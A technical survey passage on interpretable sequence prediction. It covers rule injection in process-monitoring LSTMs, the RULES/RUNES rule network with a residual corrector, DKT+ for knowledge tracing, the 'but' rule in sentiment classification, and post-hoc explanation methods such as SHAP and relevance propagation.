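De Santis and colleagues tested the models on cases where following the rules matters more. They built a second test set from random cases and extra cases in which the rules held and agreed with the true outcome. On the sepsis log, such cases made up 4% of the training data but 32% of this test set. The plain LSTM scored an F1 of 73.3, the model with all the rules 37.5, and the weighted and pruned model 90.0. On the other three logs, the weighted and pruned model beat the plain LSTM by 6.4, 9.3 and 0.8 points.

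The 16.7-point lead on sepsis is more than three times the lead on the ordinary test. Part of this lead comes from how the cases were chosen, because the extra cases are ones where the rules give the right answer, and none were added where a rule applies and gives the wrong answer. The result is relevant to an organisation that expects its future cases to follow the rules much more often than its past ones did, but it is a poor guide to accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases.

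### Rules mined from the same log

Most of the rules in these experiments came from event logs, although the term "domain knowledge" suggests something that experts know and the data do not contain. *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* (De Santis, Park and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, describes the procedure. A mining program finds rules about order, an analysis of service targets supplies rules about timing, and statistical tests find correlations between attributes and outcomes. Experts can then add rules by hand.

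An example of the third kind of rule is that complications are more likely when a patient's oxygen saturation falls below 90% after surgery. If a program found this rule by correlating saturation with complications in the log, an LSTM trained on the same log could have found it too. The rule may still help, because a log of a few hundred cases contains many accidental patterns and the rule directs the network to a pattern that has passed a statistical test. This would fit the finding that gains were smallest on the larger logs. But the benefit would then come from analysing the same data in a second way, and the experiments do not show what a doctor's knowledge would add.

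A fairer comparison would give the plain LSTM the same rules, with one extra input per rule indicating whether the case satisfies it. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with their gated network. The mining should also use only training cases, which excludes the procedure of Mezini and colleagues. The best test of knowledge from outside the log would use rules that experts wrote before anyone had looked at it.

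A rule's origin also matters for explanation. A doctor who sees the oxygen rule in a list headed "medical knowledge" will probably take it as independent support for the model's prediction. If the rule came from the same few hundred patients as the model, both may reflect peculiarities of that hospital, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### What a person can still read

The rules remain readable, and anyone can check the model's output against them. For a model trained with the 39 sepsis rules, an auditor could count how often its predictions break each rule, without looking inside the network. This is more than most opaque predictors offer, and it may be enough for a compliance department.

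A rule used only as a training signal does not explain individual predictions. When the model predicts that a case will continue, it may have learned to do so from the rule loss or from the records, and the same weights store both. Responsible-DKT has a node for each rule that applies, which a researcher can switch off, but a network trained with a rule loss alone has no such node. The nearest equivalent is to train a second network without the rule and compare the two. This measures the rule's effect on training as a whole and takes a new training run for every rule. The networks may also differ for other reasons, such as the random order of the examples.

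Logic tensor networks allow one exception, in which some rules stay in the finished model. In the companion paper, De Santis and colleagues turn these rules into additional inputs, such as whether an elderly diabetic patient requires special monitoring. The LSTM may or may not rely on them, as with any other input.

One could also keep the automaton after training and use it to remove forbidden steps from each prediction. According to De Santis and colleagues, a 2017 method by Di Francescomarino and colleagues already applied temporal rules after the network made its predictions. In the example with *a* and *b*, the filter would set the probability of ending to zero while the case is in the waiting state, so the model could never end a case in violation of the rule. The filter would also faithfully explain why the case cannot end here, which is that an *a* still requires a *b*, but not why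 the network then gives *c* a higher probability than *b*.

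## Rules learned from data, with a second network for the rest

A filter can remove forbidden steps from a prediction, but an opaque network still chooses among the permitted ones. In another approach, readable rules make the first prediction and an opaque network corrects it. Rules alone usually predict badly because much of what happens in real sequences follows no simple rule. If the model adds the correction as a separate number at the end, a person can see what the rules predicted and how much the network changed it.

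*Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) describes an early version of this approach, in which an interpretable base model makes a prediction, a second model estimates its error, and the final prediction is the sum of the two. Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken (2026), in *What Comes Next and Why*, apply the same idea to predicting the next event in a sequence. Their rule network, RULES, learns its rules from data. RUNES adds a residual network that corrects the predictions of RULES.

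### Events and time intervals

Each condition in RULES names an event and a time interval, such as "the customer bought a computer processor 2 to 21 days ago". It holds if at least one matching event falls within the interval. A rule joins one or more conditions with "and", and its conclusion is a list of logits, one for every event that could come next. The model adds up the logits of all the rules that apply:

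$$P(\text{next event}) = \text{softmax}\Big(b + \sum_j a_j\, o_j\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if rule $j$ applies and 0 otherwise, $o_j$ is the rule's list of logits, and $b$ contains a constant offset for each event. When no rule applies, only the offsets remain, so the model always makes the same prediction.

These rules can express waiting times, which the automata in the earlier sections do not use. But they have no negation, so no single rule can express in general that an *a* has not yet been followed by its *b*. They also have no variables, so a rule about repeated failure would need a separate copy for each skill, whereas one rule in a Responsible-DKT template covers them all. And because every interval is measured back from the next event, the model needs the time of that event as an input. For purchases, a user or another model would have to supply it.

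### From soft conditions to hard ones

Because training needs gradients, RULES starts with soft conditions and hardens them gradually. If the event happened $z$ days ago and the interval runs from $a$ to $b$, the value of the soft time condition can be written as

$$\pi(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(a-z)/\tau} + e^{(z-b)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during training. Suppose the interval is 2 to 21 days and the customer bought the processor 22 days ago. At a temperature of 1, the condition has a value of 0.27, so training can still widen the interval if that improves the predictions. At a temperature of 0.1, the value is 0.00005, which is as good as false.

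The choice of event hardens in a similar way. Each condition starts with a small random weight for every possible event, and by the end only the event with the largest weight counts. Each rule also has a weight for every condition, and by the end the rule holds only if every condition with a positive weight holds. The program hardens the conditions before the rules, which was more stable than hardening both at once.

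Jiang and colleagues rounded their network only after training and lost up to 18 points of accuracy. In RULES, the other weights can adapt while the conditions harden, but a clean-up is still needed afterwards to remove redundant conditions, narrow the intervals and retrain the logits. On production logs from a steel rolling mill, the clean-up shortened the average rule from 7.0 conditions to 4.1, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.1%. On a record of who contributed code to Samba, a file-sharing program, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 19.6%. Bauerschmidt and colleagues suspect that before the clean-up the rules work in complicated combinations, which can help accuracy but makes each rule less meaningful by itself.

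### One prediction and its correction

Suppose a shop sells four products, and a customer bought a computer case 20 days ago and a processor 5 days ago. The model has two rules:

- Rule A applies if the customer bought a case 3 to 15 days ago.
- Rule B applies if the customer bought a case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago.

Only rule B applies here. The offsets and rule logits below come from an illustration in the paper, but the residual network's logits are invented.

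| | Case | Processor | Motherboard | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Rule B | −3.6 | −1.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Total from the rules | −2.9 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Probability from the rules | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Residual network | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Final total | −2.9 | −1.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Final probability | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The rules slightly favour a power supply, but the residual network changes the prediction to a motherboard. A person can see how large this change is but not why it happened. The customer may already own a power supply, or the network may have learned a coincidence in the training data.

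If the customer had bought the case 10 days ago, rule A would have applied too. Its logits are 2.9 for a motherboard and 0.2 for a power supply, and the rules alone would then have given the motherboard a probability of 0.91.

When the program turns a rule's logits into text, it lists only the events whose logits are close to the rule's highest, so rule B becomes "then a motherboard or a power supply". This leaves out the rule's largest logit in absolute size, the −3.6 against buying another case. The program can also list negative conclusions, but the rules in the paper include only positive ones.

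### Freezing the rules first

After training RULES, Bauerschmidt and colleagues freeze it and train the residual network with the rules' logits already added in. The residual network is a transformer, but any sequence model, including an LSTM, could replace it. RULES has no recurrent layers, so a recurrent network in this design would only correct the rules' predictions.

Freezing stops the flexible network from learning what the rules should capture while the rules are still forming. Responsible-DKT trains both paths together, so it lacks this protection. Statisticians have found the same problem in semi-structured networks, which add the output of a readable regression to that of a deep network. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) calls the readable part identified if no truly different version of it would give the same loss. In an experiment in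 *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the readable part was not identified, and the deep network learned almost all of the effects that the readable part should have captured. Both papers solve this by removing from the deep network's output anything the readable part could express.

Freezing also changes what a rule's numbers mean. In a jointly trained model, a rule weight measures what the rule adds to the neural path. RULES learns its logits without a neural path, so they represent the best prediction that training could find with these rules alone. The residual network can still cancel a rule by learning to subtract the same amount whenever the rule applies. The subtraction would be visible in each prediction, but the pattern would be noticeable only by comparing many predictions.

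The residual network also needs the rules' logits during its training. When Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained it separately and added the two outputs afterwards, the average loss on Amazon purchases was 5.76 instead of 4.85. A separately trained network has already learned much of what the rules predict, so adding the outputs probably counts the same evidence twice.

### Recovering planted rules

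Bauerschmidt and colleagues tested whether RULES finds true rules by planting known ones in artificial sequences. Each of these data sets had 20 rules, 128 kinds of event and, in the standard version, 1,024 training sequences of 96 to 128 events. Each rule had one to eight conditions. The rules filled about 30% of the positions, and random events filled the rest. On ten entirely random data sets, RULES found no rules.

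The rules RULES learned from the other data sets closely matched planted ones, but it missed some planted rules and often replaced a long rule with a shorter one. The paper measures how well the learned rules match the planted ones and how well the planted rules match the learned ones, and the second set of scores is clearly lower. Suppose the planted rule is "case and processor, then motherboard" and RULES learns "case, then motherboard" with the right interval. The learned rule scores 1 because its only condition has a match in the planted rule. The planted rule scores 0.5 because only one of its two conditions has a match in the learned rule.

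Random events between the planted rules had little effect on how well the rules were recovered. Recovery suffered more when a rule's conclusion often failed to follow its conditions. In noisy settings, RULES predicted better than a transformer, but the planted rules were exactly the kind RULES can express, and real sequences may not follow such rules.

### Accuracy on real sequences

The five real data sets are one country's public holidays, the notes of 100 Bach chorales, the Samba contributions, the rolling mill logs and 1.76 million Amazon purchases. The last column of the table is for a model that counts which event followed the most recent few events in the training data and ignores timing. This model is similar to the baseline of Weytjens and Weber.

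| Accuracy (%) | Number of rules | RULES | RUNES | Transformer | Table of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 26 | 97.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chorales | 33 | 21.0 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Samba | 51 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 18.1 |
| Rolling mill | 77 | 34.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 67.6 |
| Amazon | 42 | 6.5 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 15.2 |

More than half of RUNES's accuracy on the rolling mill and Amazon data comes from the part of the model that people cannot read. A transformer without rules was at least as accurate on every data set, so the rules did not improve prediction. They provide a readable first guess with a small loss of accuracy, less than one point on those two data sets and 2.4 points on the chorales.

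The table of counts challenges the case for RULES more than the transformer does, because the table is also readable. It was more accurate than RULES on four of the five data sets. On Amazon it scored more than twice as high, using only the customer's last purchase. A person can read 42 rules in a few minutes but would not read all 993 rows of that table. However, a shop that only wants to explain single predictions could cite the relevant row, which shows what other customers bought next.

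Some corrections are smaller. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added a linear correction to a frozen readable model for images and other data, which improved accuracy only slightly. A correction's size depends on how much the readable model leaves out and how flexible the second model is.

### What the residual network changes

At least one rule applied in 64% of test predictions, on average. Bauerschmidt and colleagues left the Samba data out of this analysis because the residual network there remained practically untrained. The table shows what happened when a rule applied:

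| | A rule applies (%) | Both right (%) | Corrected (%) | Spoiled (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 97 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chorales | 55 | 16 | 15 | 7 | 63 |
| Rolling mill | 88 | 34 | 37 | 3 | 26 |
| Amazon | 17 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 72 |
| Average | 64 | 40 | 17 | 3 | 40 |

"Corrected" means that RULES was wrong and RUNES was right, and "spoiled" means the reverse. On average, the residual network corrected nearly six predictions for every one it spoiled.

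However, the averages make the rules look better than they are, because they give every data set the same weight. Holidays follow a calendar, and excluding that data set lowers the share of cases where both models were right from 40% to 20%. Amazon supplies 84% of the test predictions, and if every prediction counted equally, a rule would apply in only about 28% of them. On the chorales, the residual network overturned 7 of every 23 correct rule predictions, or about 30%.

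Bauerschmidt and colleagues suggest trusting the rules when the two networks agree and including the residual network's logits when they do not. Taken literally, this always gives the same prediction as RUNES, so it only affects when to offer the rules as the explanation. They also found that when the residual network changed the predicted event on the rolling mill data, small shifts in the probabilities were often harmful, while large ones almost never were. A user could therefore ignore small corrections and keep the rules' prediction. They found the thresholds separating small from large shifts on the test data, so these need checking on new sequences before anyone relies on them.

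### Reading the learned rules

Some of the rules are exactly right. From the holiday data, RULES learned that Easter Monday comes three days after Good Friday and that Whit Monday comes 11 days after Ascension Day. On Amazon it found a rule much like the running example, which predicts that a customer who has bought a processor within 21 days, a storage drive within 69 and a case within 43 will next buy a graphics card, power supply or motherboard. This was true in only 13% of the training cases where the rule applied, but that is still far above chance with 993 product categories.

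Other rules reflect coincidences in the training data. One predicts that customers who bought deodorant 62 days ago and pyjamas 87 days ago will buy an electronics accessory. It was right every time in training, but only two cases matched it. Bauerschmidt and colleagues point out that such rules are easy to filter out by how often they occur.

Many of the sensible-looking rules may reflect alphabetical order rather than the order in which customers choose products. The Amazon data give only the day of each purchase, so Bauerschmidt and colleagues put purchases from the same day in alphabetical order. Twelve of the 42 rules have a same-day purchase as their only condition, and every category they are shown predicting is either the same as the condition or later in the alphabet. One rule goes from shirts to sweaters, skirts and tunics, and another from food to fruit, pizza and poultry. The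 shirt rule accurately describes what RULES computes, but it could easily lead a shop manager to conclude that customers choose a shirt first and a sweater second.

The rules can also change from one training run to the next, because RULES starts from random weights. Before the clean-up, accuracy on the rolling mill data had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over four runs. The later stages varied much less, but they all started from the single best rule set from the first stage, so their stability does not show whether another run would find the same rules. The paper does not report how much the rule sets overlapped.

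Similar accuracy would not guarantee similar rules. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, argue that one rule set gives only a partial picture of a task, because many others may be almost as accurate. In the experiments in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), random starting weights often affected accuracy more than the order of the training data did. A cautious user would train RULES several times and put more trust in the rules that recur.

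### Inserting rules that another program found

RULES can also use conditions it did not learn itself. Bauerschmidt and colleagues ran SQS, a 2012 program that searches for recurring patterns in sequences without a neural network. They converted the patterns it found into conditions with time intervals, put these into RULES and trained only the logits.

| Accuracy (%) | Learned conditions | Conditions from SQS |
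|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 97.6 | 71.3 |
| Chorales | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| Samba | 19.6 | 13.7 |
| Rolling mill | 34.1 | 54.2 |

Searching for rules can be slow because the number of possible rules is enormous. On the Amazon data, SQS did not finish within 24 hours, while RULES took about 30 minutes. The program in *Seqret* (Siji, Cüppers and colleagues, 2025) searches for a small set of rules that together summarise the sequences well. According to Bauerschmidt and colleagues, it took 22 hours on a smaller version of the rolling mill data. RULES took one hour on the larger version.

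The rolling mill result matters most because conditions of the same form, in the same network, raised accuracy by 20 points. The 34.1% was therefore a failure of learning rather than the limit of what readable rules can predict there. Some of the gain may come from having more rules, since the program could insert up to 200, while RULES ended up with 77.

Experts could insert conditions in the same way, which would make RUNES a method of rule injection. Unlike in Responsible-DKT, the designer would write only the condition, and the model would learn its consequence from the data. This would suit a teacher who knows that three wrong answers matter but not how much, though it wouldn't suit a school that wants to enforce a principle regardless of the data.

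All of these methods need sequences of named events. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) starts from plain numbers, such as a heart trace. Its method cuts each series into short pieces, groups pieces of similar shape, and learns rules about which shape occurs where. It classifies whole series and does not predict the next event. One rule assigns a heart trace to the positive class if the signal decreases between time points 15 and 25 and increases between 30 and 40, and 83% of the traces that match are in that class. On 13 data sets, the extracted rules averaged 84.2% accuracy, and the network they came from averaged 89.1%. The method has no second network to make up the difference, so a user must choose between the readable rules and the more accurate network.

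### Measuring reliance on the opaque part

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a measure of how much an image classifier depends on its opaque part overall, which the size of each correction does not show. The classifiers first recognise named concepts, such as whiskers and a tail, and then use them to predict "cat". Many also have a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that bypasses the concepts. The measure, called the Sidechannel Independence Score, is the share of predictions that stay the same when a fixed value replaces the side channel's output.

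The residual network of RUNES is a side channel in this sense, and switching it off leaves RULES. Based on the published counts, the score on the rolling mill data is between about 32% and 59%, depending on how often RUNES and RULES made the same wrong prediction. So at least four in ten predictions on this data depend on the residual network.

A score from a small test set is also less certain than Debot and Marra suggest. They give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 cases, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

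In Debot and Marra's experiments on photographs of faces and sums of handwritten digits, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, some even when the concepts contained everything the task required. They therefore add a penalty to the training loss for every difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. In a model that judged whether a face was young, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed numbers until the penalty moved them to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

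*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another method, which switches the side channel off at random during training so that the model has to learn to predict without it. Debot and Marra tried a version of this, and it reduced reliance on the side channel less than their penalty did.

Neither method can make up for a readable part that is too simple. If the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can produce it, so the side channel has to supply the missing combination. On the digit sums, simple readable predictors were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. RULES has a similar limit, because the residual network must supply whatever the rules cannot express, even when every event has a name. Removing the opaque part altogether can also reduce accuracy. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language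 Models* (2026), a language model without its unreadable remainder scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, compared with 0.36 for the full model, so the developers kept the remainder.

Debot and Marra's penalty would be easy to add to RUNES, since the rules are already frozen and only the residual network would have to change. RUNES currently trains that network only for accuracy, with no penalty for the small changes that were often wrong on the rolling mill data.

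## The case for data-driven networks explained afterwards

A transformer without any rules predicted at least as well as RUNES on every data set, which supports the simpler policy of leaving the rules out. With enough data, a network can learn the patterns that rules describe, as well as patterns nobody thought to write down. If it behaves oddly, its designers can change the training loss. If a teacher asks about a prediction, a separate program can explain it afterwards. Nobody has to choose thresholds or check whether the rules conflict with the data.

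### When a right answer lowers the estimate

DKT is a good test of this policy because it has a known fault. Its estimate for a skill can fall after a right answer and rise after a wrong one. Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, noticed this while trying to replicate the original experiments. For example, when one pupil on ASSISTments got a subtraction question wrong at the sixth step, the predicted chance of a right answer on subtraction went up.

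The cause is the training loss. After each step $t$, DKT outputs a probability $p_t(k)$ for every skill $k$, but training scores only the output for the skill that comes next:

$$L = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \ell\big(p_t(q_{t+1}),\, a_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $q_{t+1}$ is the skill tested by the next question, $a_{t+1}$ is the pupil's answer to that question, and $\ell$ is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a question on ordering fractions usually follows one on ordering decimals. After a mistake on decimals, training then scores DKT's prediction for fractions but seldom its prediction for decimals, so the estimate for decimals can rise or fall.

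Pupils more likely learn decimals and fractions together than in sequence, although a defender of DKT could say that the network has identified decimals as a prerequisite for fractions. Yeung and Yeung found that when pupils got a decimals question wrong and a fractions question came next, they also got the fractions question wrong 82% of the time. In the opposite order, the figure was 80%. A prerequisite should produce a larger difference between the two orders.

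### Repairing the fault without rules

Yeung and Yeung's repaired version, DKT+, adds three terms to the loss:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + \alpha r + \beta s + \gamma v$$

The term $r$ is the average of $\ell(p_t(q_t), a_t)$, the loss between the prediction for the skill the pupil has just practised and the answer just given. If the pupil got decimals wrong and the network still predicts 0.7 for decimals, the loss is −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.20. A prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22.

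The other two terms discourage sudden swings in the outputs. Here $s$ is the average absolute change from one step to the next, across all skills, and $v$ is the average squared change. One skill that moves by 0.4 adds as much to $s$ as four skills that each move by 0.1, but four times as much to $v$. The designer sets the strength of each term with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

The table compares the two versions on five data sets. Yeung and Yeung score the direction of the updates between −1 and 1. The table shows that score converted to the share of updates that move in the right direction, meaning up after a correct answer and down after a wrong one.

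| Data | AUC: DKT | AUC: DKT+ | Right direction: DKT | Right direction: DKT+ | Average change per step: DKT | Average change per step: DKT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.821 | 0.823 | 65% | 72% | 0.083 | 0.023 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 81% | 91% | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.734 | 0.729 | 56% | 65% | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| Engineering course | 0.816 | 0.835 | 37% | 74% | 0.136 | 0.007 |
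| Simulated pupils | 0.826 | 0.826 | 42% | 95% | 0.043 | 0.020 |

The direction of the updates improved on every data set, and prediction got slightly worse on only one. On the engineering course, where most of DKT's updates had gone the wrong way, the repair also raised the AUC by 0.019. But more than a quarter of the updates on the 2009 data still went the wrong way.

Some of those updates may be reasonable. In the Bayesian cell described earlier, with its 15% chance of learning from each question, a pupil's probability of mastery can rise from 5% to 16% after a wrong answer, because the chance that the pupil learned from the attempt outweighs the evidence of the mistake. A perfect direction score is therefore not the right target, although a score below one half is hard to defend.

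The term $r$ also encodes the teaching knowledge that a pupil who has just got a skill right will probably get it right again. It differs from a written rule mainly because it has no threshold and applies to every skill at once.

### The "A but B" rule

Researchers in sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, have disagreed about whether a network needs to be given a rule or can learn it from data. The rule gives a sentence containing "but" the sentiment of the part after "but", so "The acting is fine but the plot is a mess" is negative.

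Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, taught networks this rule with a teacher and a student. The student is an ordinary network. The teacher is the student's own prediction after a correction by the rule:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-C(1-r(y))}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the student's probability for label $y$, $r(y)$ is the truth value of the rule if the sentence has that label, and $C$ is 6. For a "but" sentence, $r(y)$ is $(1+b)/2$ for the positive label and $(2-b)/2$ for the negative one, where $b$ is the student's probability that the second clause, read on its own, is positive.

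Suppose the student gives the sentence about the plot a 0.6 probability of being positive and the clause "the plot is a mess" only 0.1. The rule has a truth value of 0.55 for "positive" and 0.95 for "negative". The corrected weights are 0.6 × e^(−2.7) ≈ 0.040 and 0.4 × e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.296, so the teacher's probability for "positive" is 0.040/0.336 ≈ 0.12. For a sentence without "but", the teacher's probabilities are the same as the student's.

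The student trains on a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's predictions, a process called distillation. The teacher's share starts near zero, because its early predictions are poor, and reaches about 40% after ten passes. Each update derives a new teacher from the improved student. After training, a user can run the student alone, which contains no explicit rule, or apply the rule to each of its predictions.

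Hu and colleagues reported that both uses of the rule helped on a standard set of film reviews, and that distillation helped more. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) reran the published code from 100 random starting points and averaged the results.

| Accuracy (%) | Hu and colleagues, all sentences | Average of 100 runs, all sentences | Average of 100 runs, "but" sentences |
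|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.2 | 87.7 | 80.3 |
| Rule in training only | 88.8 | 88.0 | 82.2 |
| Rule applied to predictions only | 87.9 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Both | 89.3 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

On average, distillation adds about 0.3 points instead of 1.6, while applying the rule to finished predictions adds about one, which reverses the original conclusion. In a separate set of 100 runs without any rule, accuracy varied between 83.5% and 87.2% depending only on the random start, so a gain of 1.6 points from one run could easily be luck. The rule corrected about 20 of the roughly 210 test sentences with "but", which accounts for essentially the whole gain when it is applied at the end.

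Hu and colleagues' results for a recurrent network fit this pattern. Their sentiment network was convolutional, which means it scans short runs of words, but they also used an LSTM to find names of people and organisations in text. The rules for this task excluded impossible label sequences, such as one that begins a person's name and continues it as an organisation's. The F1 score was 89.6 without rules, 89.8 for the student and 91.1 with the rules applied to predictions.

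### Learning the rule from more text

The evidence so far favours rules, provided they stay in use after training. Krishna and colleagues then replaced the network's word embeddings with ELMo embeddings, from a recurrent language model trained on millions of sentences. ELMo computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector varies with context, unlike an ordinary embedding, which is the same in every sentence.

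| Accuracy (%), average of 100 runs | All sentences | "But" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 86.0 | 78.7 |
| The same, with the rule applied to predictions | 86.5 | 83.4 |
| ELMo | 88.9 | 86.5 |
| ELMo, with the rule applied to predictions | 89.0 | 87.2 |

The two tables are not comparable, because the networks in this one trained only on labels for whole sentences, while those in the previous table also had labels for phrases. In this table, ELMo without the rule beats the ordinary network with it, and adding the rule to ELMo makes no significant difference. ELMo's predictions also needed only about half as much correction to satisfy the rule as the ordinary network's did. These results are the best evidence in the dispute that a network can learn a rule without being given it.

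However, the comparison is between one rule and a large amount of extra text. A school with a few hundred pupils has no equivalent source of data, so it could still benefit from a rule that a larger organisation would not need.

Krishna and colleagues also asked nine people to rate each of the "but" sentences. The rule helped most on sentences whose sentiment people found ambiguous, and it reduced average accuracy on the clearest ones. The rule may also fail on other kinds of text. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) reports that the rule lowered accuracy on customer reviews, where Hu and colleagues had found a small gain.

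Later studies examined whether the networks classify these sentences for the right reason. *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2022) tested 16 classifiers, including versions with ELMo and with BERT, a later language model. Distillation again added almost nothing to accuracy, and BERT was the most accurate. The study then used the explanation method LIME to score how much each word contributed, and counted a sentence only if the classifier got it right and the words after "but" mattered significantly more than those before it. Every classifier met both conditions on fewer than 25% of the sentences. *PERCY* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023), a larger study of 40 classifiers, found the same limit.

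This weakens the claim that the networks learned the rule, but the test is strict. A clause of four or five words provides few data points for a significance test, so a classifier could rely on the right clause and still fail. The score also depends on how accurately LIME explains the network.

### Language models as knowledge tracers

If ELMo could learn about "but" from pretraining on text, a large language model might learn enough about mathematics and pupils in the same way to replace both the rules and DKT. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) tested this with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model. It used about 450,000 answers from ASSISTments and compared Llama with a small gated recurrent network on 724 pupils who were in neither model's training data. Llama received each pupil's history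 as a list of quiz numbers, skill names and results, and had to output 1 or 0 for the next answer.

| Model | AUC | Updates in the wrong direction | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.83 | 41% | 51 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, without further training | 0.69 | 50% | none |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the same pupils | 0.77 | 45% | 198 hours |

DKT was better on both measures, and its training used one modest graphics processor, while Llama's used two much more powerful ones. Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that DKT's updates are stable and go in the right direction, but a 41% error rate does not support the claim about direction. They did not include DKT+, which would have shown how much of the problem a better loss function removes.

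The prompts left out the question text, so Llama could not use much of its mathematical knowledge. Hooshyar and colleagues also review other work in which GPT-4 and GLM-4 matched deep knowledge-tracing models at predicting single answers when the prompts included rich descriptions.

Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, did include the question text. They tested predictions for 1,600 pupils on an online platform, where always predicting a right answer would have been correct 66.5% of the time. DKT reached 71.8% and a small attention-based model 72.7%. GPT-4o mini (58.6%), Qwen2.5 7B (64.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (66.5%) all failed to beat the constant guess. After fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 71.0%, close to DKT. The researchers estimated that serving 100,000 pupils for a year would cost under $2 with the specialised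 models and at least $1,230 with the language models.

Both studies used small models, far behind the best available in late 2026, so they do not show how well a leading model would do. However, they show that a small network trained on pupils' answers is hard to beat for its price. Even a language model that predicted better would not solve the problem of explanation. Hooshyar and colleagues point out that the reasons it gives may be plausible without describing how it reached the prediction.

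### Explaining a finished network

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction without looking inside the network, by changing the input and observing how the output changes. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance with some of a pupil's answers missing, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) notes that LIME includes at most ten features by default. An explanation of a prediction based on 50 answers could therefore leave out 40 of them.

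SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Each input receives the average change it makes to the prediction when the inputs are added one by one, over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of inputs that excludes $i$, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $f(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are present.

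The toy network from the beginning, which read two right answers and then a wrong one, is small enough to work out by hand. If a missing answer counts as an input of 0, the prediction with no answers is 0.50. Adding the answers in their real order changes it to 0.58, then 0.68, then 0.32. Averaged over all six possible orders, the contributions are +0.046 for the first right answer, +0.109 for the second and −0.334 for the mistake. They add up to −0.179, the change from 0.500 to 0.321. The second right answer contributes more than the first because this network gives more weight to recent events, so the explanation is accurate here.

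SHAP is harder to apply to real histories. A history of fifty answers has more than 10¹⁵ possible subsets, so SHAP has to estimate the averages from a sample. Deleting answers also creates histories unlike any in the training data, and the network's predictions for those may be erratic. The result also depends on what the analyst chooses to replace a missing answer with.

### Relevance propagation on a knowledge tracer

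Layer-wise relevance propagation works inside the network, passing the prediction backwards layer by layer and giving each unit a share, called its relevance, in proportion to what it contributed. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit's value of 2, a relevance of 1 for that unit splits into 1.5 and −0.5. The method needs only one backward pass and no altered copies of the input.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, applied the method to an LSTM trained on ASSISTments. In one example, the network predicted a 0.746 chance that a pupil would get a subtraction question right, based on seven earlier answers:

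| Earlier question | Answer | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Right | 0.15 |
| Addition | Right | 0.17 |
| Area of a rectangle | Wrong | −0.05 |
| Area of a rectangle | Right | 0.09 |
| Subtraction | Wrong | −0.20 |
| Subtraction | Right | 0.50 |
| Subtraction | Right | 0.58 |

A teacher would find this ranking sensible, with the recent subtraction answers mattering most, addition somewhat and geometry hardly at all. However, the scores cannot be read as percentage points, because they add up to 1.24 instead of 0.746. This is probably because this version discards the share that belongs to the network's constant offsets.

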